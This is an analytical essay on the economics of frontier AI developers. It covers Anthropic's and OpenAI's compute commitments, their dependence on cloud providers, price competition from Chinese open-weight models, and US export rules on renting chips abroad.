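At the end of September, Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines, about twice what falls due in the first year. The November listing raised another $81.3 billion, some of which went to existing shareholders.

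### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing and has put it off until 2027, so its contracts are much harder to add up. In November 2025 Sam Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI had told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The second figure is a spending target over a shorter period, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI cancelled anything.

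OpenAI's largest contracts announced by early 2026 were $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. Adding Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, would overstate OpenAI's commitments, because the project overlaps with the Oracle contract and OpenAI expects to share its cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, so the $600 billion target equals 12 years of sales at that rate. The equivalent for Anthropic is 13 years. OpenAI plans to spend faster relative to its sales, because its figure covers spending up to 2030, while about half of Anthropic's falls due after that.

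OpenAI's cheap early contracts could help it in a price war, as it expected in June. A developer's average cost per unit of compute is

average cost = share on old contracts × old price + share bought now × current price

If the current price is twice the old one, a developer that buys a fifth of its compute at the current price and the rest at the old price pays 1.2 times the old price on average. One that buys half at the current price pays 1.5 times. If both sell at a price that just covers the first developer's costs, the second loses money. Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases suggest that OpenAI has this kind of advantage, though nobody outside the two companies knows their average costs. If rents fell below the old prices, OpenAI would be at a disadvantage, because newer buyers could pay less.

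Take-or-pay contracts can also intensify a price war. A developer must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them, so serving another customer on idle chips costs it little more than the electricity. Under some contracts, it must pay for the power regardless of use too. The developer is therefore better off selling idle capacity at almost any price than leaving it unused. The American developers had few idle chips in 2026, but if several of them ordered too much computing for 2028, they could push prices down even without Chinese competition.

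### Falling prices and fixed bills

Customers can cut their spending far faster than Anthropic can cut its own. Usage-based sales made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could therefore strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

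A small change in prices has a large effect on the company's losses because it operates close to break-even. It lost $567 million on operations in the third quarter. If its average price had been 20% lower and use had stayed the same, revenue would have been $3.4 billion lower and the loss would have grown to about $4 billion, or slightly less because reseller fees would also have fallen. The company would have needed 25% more use to make up the lost revenue, and it had no spare chips to serve that demand.

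Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, does not expect lower prices to shrink the market. He told AFP, in a report carried by TechCentral.ie, that total AI spending would not fall even if prices dropped 90%, provided use kept growing at its current pace. Morningstar's figures show a larger drop in the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026, while spending rose.

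Anthropic's accounts mostly support him. Its second-quarter revenue was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while its compute costs were only 300% higher, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic also told investors that its September price cuts had preserved its margins.

In the third quarter, compute spending rose from 48% to 58% of revenue. Part of the increase came from the short-term purchases, so it reflected strong demand as well as slower sales growth. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners expects Anthropic to return to profit within a quarter or two and then slip back into losses, according to Infobae.

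Khan's argument is also about the whole market, which can grow while Anthropic loses customers to cheaper models. The growth in use also has to continue for years. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) argues that many large companies still use AI only for basic tasks and run only a handful of agents. That leaves plenty of room for growth, but it also means Anthropic has ordered chips for customers who are not yet ready to use that computing.

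### Who loses if a developer cannot pay

Lenders would bear part of the loss, because they finance the chips and buildings that developers rent. In October Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the equipment will be sold and Broadcom will cover any shortfall between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

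Suppose Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion. Broadcom would pay $14 billion to raise the lenders' recovery to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. A low sale price is a serious possibility. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA warned that TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies use them.

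Epoch AI describes a similar arrangement for buildings, in which Google supports the loans if the data-centre company Fluidstack stops paying rent. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that financing is unlikely to be the next limit on compute. However, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, argues that such guarantees protect individual lenders but may concentrate the risk in the wider financial system.

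Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of its lease payments by issuing notes to Broadcom, normally at 9% interest. If its revenue fails to meet agreed conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. A price war that cut Anthropic's revenue enough to miss those conditions would therefore also worsen its borrowing terms.

The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than investors expect: falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives. In its Financial Stability Report of November 2026, the Bank of England warned that complicated, circular financing could spread trouble from one part of the market to another, Reuters reported. It also warned that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, according to the same Reuters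 report.

Both institutions were describing what would happen if revenue fell short, not predicting that it would. Chinese price competition could cause a shortfall. Slow adoption by big companies or an American rival with a better model would do the same damage.

### What the companies say they are buying for

Anthropic has repeatedly cited growing demand as its reason for buying computing. When it ordered Google's chips in October 2025, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said they would meet "exponentially growing demand". When it raised money in May 2026, Anthropic linked its new capacity to growing demand for Claude. In the September draft of its prospectus, it predicted that demand for advanced AI would exceed supply and would be "limited principally by the availability of compute".

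The company has reason to stress demand because it is about to sell shares, but its customers confirm the demand. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity shortages had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

Anthropic's second reason for buying computing is competition. It told investors that without enough compute it might be unable to train competitive models, and that it competes for capacity with larger companies that build their own AI. Financial Express reports that it named Google and OpenAI, both American, as its primary competitors among frontier developers. Anthropic also warned that advanced models may become harder to tell apart. That warning could cover Chinese models, but it is a concern about prices, and by itself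 would be a reason to buy less computing.

The timing of the commitments also fits customer demand better than a reaction to Chinese competition. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments stood at $54.6 billion at the end of 2025, 11 months after DeepSeek's R1. They then rose almost fivefold to $265.6 billion in six months, as its sales grew rapidly. New and amended contracts signed after June added about $245 billion of minimum payments. Such deals take months to negotiate, so K3 is very unlikely to have prompted all of them. Even if it had, it would account for little more than a quarter of the total.

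Foreign developers add directly to Anthropic's demand for compute as customers. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from users who broke its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these users likely include AI companies distilling Claude. Applied to revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, 5–7% would be $1.7–2.3 billion. The estimate covers every kind of violation, so Chinese developers' share could be much smaller.

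OpenAI has cited China far more openly, mainly when asking the US government for help. In its March 2025 comments on the White House's planned AI strategy, it wrote that DeepSeek had shown the American lead was narrow and shrinking. In a letter to the White House science office that October, it said China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the US only 51. It urged the US to build 100 gigawatts a year and asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers.

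The power figures cover whole countries, and most of China's new capacity serves factories and homes, so they are a poor guide to how much compute Chinese developers can use, which depends more on chips. OpenAI was also writing to officials who care about beating China and decide on permits and tax credits. The letters are good evidence that Chinese competition helps American developers argue for faster construction, but weak evidence that it determined how much compute OpenAI ordered.

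## Dependence on cloud providers

The cloud companies that Anthropic must pay for computing also sell its models, own its shares and build competing models. Chinese open-weight models give these companies something else to sell, which should strengthen them in negotiations with American developers. There is little sign of this so far. Anthropic makes about the same share of its sales through cloud providers as it did in 2025, and OpenAI has become less tied to Microsoft.

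### Supplier, shareholder, reseller and competitor

A single cloud provider can rent chips to a developer, own part of it, sell the developer's models to cloud customers for a fee, and offer models of its own.

| Role | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | Minimum spending until 2036 | Minimum spending until 2033 | $250 billion of extra cloud services |
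| Shareholder | 14.7%, without votes | 13.7%, without votes | About 24% |
| Reseller | Sells Claude through its Bedrock service | Sells Claude through Google Cloud | Sells OpenAI's models through Azure |
| Competitor | Nova and Ergo models | Gemini models | MAI models |

The two stakes in Anthropic come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* and apply after the November listing. Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares, but it chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. Neither Amazon nor Google can outvote Anthropic's management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon has neither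 a board seat nor an observer at board meetings.

Cloud providers' influence comes from contracts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Their customers buy Claude through existing cloud accounts, and the provider bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. In return, Anthropic reached businesses it would have needed a far larger sales force to find.

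Anthropic sells its models through cloud providers that also compete with it. It warned investors that these providers can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing, according to NDTV Profit.

Microsoft has better terms for reselling OpenAI's models than cloud providers have for reselling Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft used to give OpenAI 20% of what its cloud service, Azure, earned from OpenAI's models, but now keeps all of it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Anthropic received about 84 cents of each dollar that cloud providers earned from Claude in 2025. OpenAI also gives Microsoft a reported 20% of its own revenue.

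Microsoft's income from OpenAI was $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft did not say how much of this was its share of OpenAI's revenue and how much was payment for computing. If OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, a 20% share would be $2.5 billion a quarter, leaving about $7.5 billion for cloud services.

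OpenAI has gained freedom in two steps. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI, which promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft (2025) said the agreement would strengthen the partnership. OpenAI (2026) then announced an amendment on 27 April that it described as giving both companies flexibility and certainty. Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious* lists the terms:

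- OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud, although they normally come out first on Azure.
- Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032, but no longer exclusively.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total limit.

### How open-weight models change the bargaining

A standard economic model of bargaining starts from each side's fallback, which is what it would earn without a deal. It then assumes that the two sides split equally whatever the deal adds:

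developer's share = developer's fallback + (joint gain − both fallbacks) ÷ 2

Suppose a developer and a cloud provider can earn 100 together, while the developer could earn 30 alone and the provider 10. A deal adds 60, and if they split that gain evenly, the developer gets 60 in total and the provider gets 40. If the provider can host open-weight models, the amount it could earn without the developer might rise to 30. The deal then adds only 40, and each side gets 50. The developer loses 10 even if the provider keeps selling the developer's models as before.

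| Situation | Developer's fallback | Cloud's fallback | Developer gets | Cloud gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No good open-weight models | 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| The cloud can host them | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| They also take some of the developer's direct customers | 20 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| The cloud can host them, but the developer can turn to other clouds | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |

The cloud's fallback includes income from open models only if it comes from Claude customers who would switch to one on the same cloud if Claude were no longer available there. A bank that already runs Kimi on Amazon's cloud will keep doing so whether or not Amazon sells Claude, so that income doesn't affect the bargain. Other Claude customers would follow Claude to Google or Microsoft. A rise in the fallback from 10 to 30 therefore assumes that the cloud could recover a fifth of the joint gain from customers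 who wanted Claude but would settle for something cheaper.

The bargaining model also applies only to terms that are still open to negotiation. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon and Google are fixed for years, so a new Chinese AI model can't raise them, but it could affect resale fees, the price of extra capacity and the next set of contracts. Even without Chinese models, the cloud providers had a strong fallback in 2026, because chips were scarce and other customers wanted them.

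### Chinese models on American clouds

The large American clouds quickly began hosting Chinese models. Microsoft put DeepSeek's R1 on Azure on 29 January 2025, nine days after its release, and Amazon offered it the next day. Microsoft's interests as a cloud provider already differed from OpenAI's. It added R1 while investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had improperly taken data from OpenAI's service, as Bloomberg reported that week.

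Amazon added Alibaba's Qwen3 to Bedrock in September 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax's M2 that December. Google also began hosting DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025. DeepSeek had published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access to a model without paying its developer. Qwen3's licence also allows this.

Hosting also helps a Chinese developer that is short of chips. In *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, as saying that publishing a model's weights lets its developer benefit from computing capacity that other companies have built. Chan expected big hosting platforms to offer Kimi K3 once its weights were published.

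But the best Chinese models are no longer free to host. Moonshot has reportedly sought a share of up to 30% from the big American clouds, which makes K3 less useful to them as a fallback than R1 was.

An open model is also not necessarily more profitable for a cloud than Claude. At the 2025 rate, a cloud keeps 16 cents of each dollar a customer spends on Claude. The table shows the most the cloud could spend on running an open model and still earn 16 cents if the customer moved the same work to it.

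| Price of the open model for the same work | If its developer gets nothing | If its developer gets 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 cents | 34 cents | 19 cents |
| 20 cents | 4 cents | Impossible |

The cloud provider may also lose some of what Anthropic pays it for the computing Claude uses, unless the contract's minimum payment makes up for the loss. For the provider, a very cheap model is therefore a poor replacement for Claude unless the customer uses far more of it. The cheap model is much more attractive to the provider when the customer would never have paid for Claude, but those customers don't affect the provider's bargaining with Anthropic.

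Cloud providers can avoid paying other developers by building cheap models themselves. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of Opus 5.5's cost. Adjusted for success rates, each completed task costs about 13% as much with Ergo as with Opus 5.5. The same article reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro outperformed Ergo on two coding tests.

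Ergo improves Amazon's fallback in the same way as a hosted Chinese model does, but without the licence fee or the political risk. Other clouds can download it too, so Amazon can't expect to charge much more than the cost of running it. Amazon had reasons to build its own models before Chinese ones became popular. It launched the Nova family in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1.

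### What limits the clouds' power

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware. The CNA article *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that the company is also moving from renting ordinary cloud services to using dedicated data centres and leasing chips directly. If Amazon offered worse terms for new capacity, Anthropic could order it elsewhere.

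The threat is weaker for work that already runs on Amazon's chips. Anthropic told investors that moving this work would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. Anthropic would also still owe Amazon the contract's minimum payments. Some of its other arrangements replace one dependence with another. Google designed the TPUs that Anthropic leases from Broadcom, and SpaceXAI, which rents it Nvidia chips, develops the competing Grok models. All four chip families that Anthropic uses depend on factories run by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which at times has been unable to meet demand.

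OpenAI has also reduced its reliance on one supplier by signing contracts with Oracle and Amazon and planning to design its own chips with Broadcom. It wanted other resellers as well, so that it could reach more customers. According to Windows Central, its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in a memo leaked in April 2026 that the partnership with Microsoft had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", and called demand since OpenAI's February deal with Amazon "staggering". Windows Central does not mention any foreign competitor in its account of the memo.

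Cloud providers also rely on very few customers. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $2 trillion that customers had contracted to pay Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, The Decoder reports. It attributes over 40% of Google's portion to Anthropic, based on a deal reported at $200 billion. That share would be about a quarter if calculated from the $114.5 billion minimum that Hindustan Times reports from Anthropic's October prospectus.

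Microsoft is even more exposed in AI, where around 70% of its business depends on OpenAI, according to an analysis of its filings in Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Bishop (2026), *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brings Microsoft more money than either Xbox or search and advertising. A cloud provider can't easily threaten to drop a customer that large, even if it has plenty of Chinese models to sell.

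Veni Dhir of ADP Ventures, an investment firm, says in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) that infrastructure suppliers earn the most certain returns from AI. Take-or-pay contracts support this view, but only while the developers can pay. Oracle's shares fell 45% between September 2025, when it announced its large contract with OpenAI, and May 2026.

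Owning shares in a developer gives a cloud provider only a fairly weak reason not to overcharge it. If Amazon took an extra dollar in fees from Anthropic, it would lose roughly 15 cents as a shareholder and still be 85 cents better off. The stake matters more in a crisis, because a default by Anthropic would wipe out Amazon's gains on its investment as well as the cloud contract. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in such gains, before tax, in the first quarter of 2026 alone (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*).

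Many customers also insist on frontier models. Even on Vercel, where switching is easy, the models that the most teams use are not Chinese. The Decoder cites a report that linked much of Google Cloud's 63% growth in the first quarter of 2026 to Claude. If Google stopped selling Claude, many of those customers could buy it from Amazon or Microsoft, so Google's fallback is probably closer to the 10 in the bargaining example than to the 30.

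### What competition authorities have found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began examining these partnerships in January 2024. On 17 January 2025, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud providers had obtained shares in the developers, rights to part of their revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to use their work exclusively. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud.

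The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, raise the cost of switching cloud providers, and give the providers sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. DeepSeek released R1 three days after the report came out, so the staff could not consider how Chinese open-weight models would affect the cloud providers' bargaining position. Their concern about switching costs has held up better than their concern about exclusivity, since OpenAI and Anthropic both now sell through several cloud providers.

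Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that none of the same three partnerships qualified for a full merger investigation. It found in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. A separate British inquiry into cloud services reported in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. If AI customers are equally reluctant to move, more of them would switch to an open model on their existing cloud than change clouds to keep using Claude. Open models would then be a stronger fallback for a cloud provider that lost Claude.

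The US Department of Justice came closest to breaking up one of the partnerships. In its case against Google's search monopoly, it proposed in November 2024 requiring Google to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that the sale would harm the company, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. Forcing a cloud provider to sell its stake in a developer reduces the provider's influence, but it can also cut off money the developer needs to compete with larger companies, including the provider itself.

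Anthropic says in its prospectus that its ties to cloud providers have already attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

### Deeper dependence or a different kind

The share of Anthropic's revenue from sales through cloud providers hardly changed as Chinese models spread in 2026, which suggests that Chinese competition had not made Anthropic more dependent on them for sales. The share was 47% in 2025, counting only Amazon and Google, and 48% in the first half of 2026, with Microsoft included. Most of the increase since 2023 came earlier, as businesses began to buy Claude through the cloud accounts they already had. The half-year figures end before K3 came out, so they can't show its effect.

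The clouds' fees might have changed more than their sales. Anthropic's payments to all the partners that sell its models rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Sales through the three clouds came to about $7.8 billion in the later period. If the clouds received all of the increase, they kept at least 35 cents of each dollar of sales, about twice the 2025 rate of 16 cents. This would fit the bargaining model, in which a cloud's share rises when its fallback improves. But the payments also went to other partners, and Microsoft may have negotiated different terms from Amazon and Google. At the 2025 rate, the clouds would have received only about $1.3 billion, and the rest would have gone to other partners. Anthropic's actual rates would show whether the clouds' share rose, but they aren't public.

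OpenAI, by contrast, has become more independent of its cloud provider. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27% in October 2025 to 24% in September 2026, and its exclusive rights ended during the same period. Chinese competition may have made Microsoft more willing to accept these changes, since it had other models to sell, but OpenAI's need for more computing and more resellers explains them just as well. OpenAI also gained some of this independence by promising to spend more with Microsoft.

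Foreign competition has therefore changed how American developers depend on cloud providers more than how much they depend on them. The developers rely less on any single provider, and the providers can offer customers a wider choice of models. The developers have committed to buying much more computing, mainly to meet demand from their own customers.

A long price war could still deepen Anthropic's dependence on cloud providers by increasing its need for their investment. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in instalments of $5 billion that depend on how much computing capacity is in place. Google has about $20 billion left to provide. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie its funding to revenue targets, which are redacted in the public version of the contract. If cheap Chinese models reduced Anthropic's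 revenue enough to miss those targets, Google could withhold money when Anthropic most needed it to pay its computing bills, some of which it owes to Google.

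## The same pressure on developers outside the United States

Chinese developers compete with American ones mainly outside China, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there. At home they compete with one another. American pressure reaches them more through export controls, which keep them short of chips, so they design models that need less computing and let other companies run them. Their launch dates seem to depend more on Chinese rivals and the Chinese calendar than on American releases. That could change in 2027, because a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the overseas data centres where some of them train their models.

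### Less computing per token

Mixture-of-experts designs such as Kimi K3's save the most computation, because they send each token to only a few of the model's experts. At about two operations per parameter used, each K3 token takes about 208 billion operations. It would take 27 times as many if K3 used all its parameters. DeepSeek's models are similarly sparse, according to its technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

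| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reading | 552 billion | 8 billion | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, writing | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

Sparse designs reduce arithmetic but not memory, because the chips still have to hold every expert. SemiAnalysis lists K3's weights at 1.4 terabytes, in a format that takes about four bits per parameter. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a company needs at least 18 of them just to store one copy of the weights.

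Long texts add to the computing and memory a model needs. A standard model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. It also keeps a record of the earlier tokens in memory. DeepSeek's V4 models compress that record and, in some layers, use only the most relevant parts of it. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computing per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for the record. The savings shrink on shorter texts, and on very short ones V4 Pro may need more computing than V3.2 because it uses more parameters per token.

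V4.1 Flash, from September 2026, goes further by letting most of the tokens in a customer's prompt skip the last 20 of its 40 layers. This suits coding agents, which read far more text than they write.

Chinese developers are also making training more efficient. Moonshot AI puts K3's "scaling efficiency" at about 2.5 times K2's, so the new design should need about 40% of the computing to reach the same result. K3's training run was probably about seven times as large as K2's. With the old design, Moonshot would have needed a run about 17 times as large as K2's to match K3. These figures are rough, and they compare K3 with Moonshot's own year-old model, not an American one.

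A chip shortage gives developers a strong reason to make their models more efficient, but the Chinese price war would make this worthwhile anyway, and OpenAI has cut its own computing per token without having such a shortage imposed on it. Chinese developers also publish many of their methods, so American companies can adopt them. Efficiency therefore helps Chinese developers keep up, but it doesn't easily give them a lasting advantage. DeepSeek's own tests of reasoning put V4 Pro about three to six months behind the best American models.

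### Moonshot runs out of chips

Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. On 19 July it stopped selling new subscriptions and kept its chips for existing members. Demand had nearly reached its capacity within 48 hours, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Moonshot AI pauses new signups for Kimi K3*. Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches, and split its membership into a general plan and a coding plan to match computing more closely to use. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, connected the pause with China's wider shortage of AI chips.

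Moonshot paused new Kimi K3 subscriptions before it had published the model's weights. For its first 11 days, K3 was in effect a closed model that only Moonshot could run. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* treated the pause as evidence against the idea that open source reduces the need for computing, but it is better evidence of what happens to a Chinese developer without open weights. Once Moonshot published the weights, other companies could serve the customers it had turned away.

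Moonshot had a milder version of this problem a year earlier, when it admitted that K2 was running very slowly. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model in 2025 to avoid the same trouble. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argued at the time that chip shortages help explain why Chinese developers publish their weights, since a hosting company in New York can run the models on Nvidia chips that DeepSeek can't buy.

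A chip shortage can't fully explain why developers publish open models, because Meta published strong ones while it had plenty of chips. Publishing them is also an expensive way to deal with a shortage, because the companies that host the models keep most of the money unless a licence like K3's requires them to share it.

### Release dates and rivals at home

The dates in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), together with those of K2 and K3.1 Pro, give Moonshot's recent record:

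| Model | Release | Months since the previous one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | – |
| Kimi K2, updated | 4 September 2025 | About 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 4.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | About 4 |

Moonshot releases something every few months, but the intervals show no clear trend. DeepSeek releases its main models much more slowly. V4 came 16 months after V3, which was released in December 2024.

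Chinese model launches often come in clusters. In February 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5 and MiniMax's M2.5 came out within about a day of each other. ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 on 14 February, and Alibaba released Qwen3.5 two days later, on the eve of the Lunar New Year. Anthropic and OpenAI had both launched models on 5 February. That left Chinese developers too little time to train a model in response, though it could have led one of them to shift a release date slightly.

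The Lunar New Year holiday is a better explanation. DeepSeek had released R1 nine days before the previous Lunar New Year and won a huge audience over the break, so its competitors had good reason to want the same. Z.ai and MiniMax had also listed their shares the month before and had new investors to impress. The July launches of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max similarly came around the time of the national AI conference in Shanghai.

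American models influence what Chinese developers build more than when they launch it. DeepSeek's report on V4 compares the model with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as with Chinese competitors. Distillation also makes the timing of Chinese post-training depend on American launches, since a developer can only train on a model's outputs once the model is available.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

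Since October 2023, US rules have barred companies from exporting advanced chips to a third country for a business headquartered in China. The rules did not clearly cover renting. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand installed large numbers of Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies rented time on them.

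Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. In July the White House alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips to create K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*.

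BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) announced the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A supplier or data-centre operator now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre outside the US will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". For a single chip, this is

performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits per number

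An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit is 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

At 25% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^22 operations a day. At that rate, training K2 would take six months, and training K3 would take over three years if the rough estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations is right. The limit therefore rules out training a flagship model without a licence, but it allows small experiments and a fair amount of inference. The chips' memory could hold about 40 copies of K3, though serving customers would also use some of it.

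BIS tried to anticipate the obvious ways around the rule. Data centres that share work count as one. A customer counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China, even if it is a subsidiary in Singapore or rents through an intermediary. Chip sellers must check who their customers' customers are, and if a data centre won't say, the seller is presumed to know of a violation. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, which BIS will decide case by case.

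The rule does not reach a Chinese company that rents chips located in the US, because those chips haven't been exported. The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a law giving it power over remote access, apparently because BIS thought it needed one.

### How much the rule could delay

Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could stretch to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The person said capacity in China could not make up the shortfall, and estimated that Kimi K4 might be delayed until around mid-2027.

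The six-month figure is based on counting K2, K2.5 and K3 as major releases, but not K3.1 Pro. If only new whole numbers count as generations, as is usual for American models, K3 came a year after K2, and K4 would come about a year after K3. The estimate still implies a delay, because at its earlier pace Moonshot would have released another major model in January. But if Moonshot released a new generation every year, it would be about as fast as OpenAI or Anthropic, rather than half as fast.

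The delay would also affect how far behind Moonshot is. If its lag grows by a day for each day without a new model, then

average lag = lag on release day + interval ÷ 2

If a Chinese developer's models are five months behind American ones on release day, its average lag is eight months when it releases every six months and 11 months when it releases every 12. The lag for China as a whole would grow by less, because other Chinese developers would release models in between. American developers would gain some time to test their own models, at least as far as Chinese competition is concerned.

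All this depends on Moonshot losing its access entirely, and BIS may grant some licences. Moonshot has already tried to rent more computing in Europe, where the same limit applies, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. It has also scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, The Information reported. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-east Asian countries.

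Z.ai's delay began before the rule could have had much effect. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American developers' improved defences against distillation, and said the rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

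Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the two American measures to affect developers at different times. Stopping distillation would hurt post-training and so delay smaller updates first. Losing rented chips would hurt the big pre-training runs behind new flagship models, and that effect would take longer to appear.

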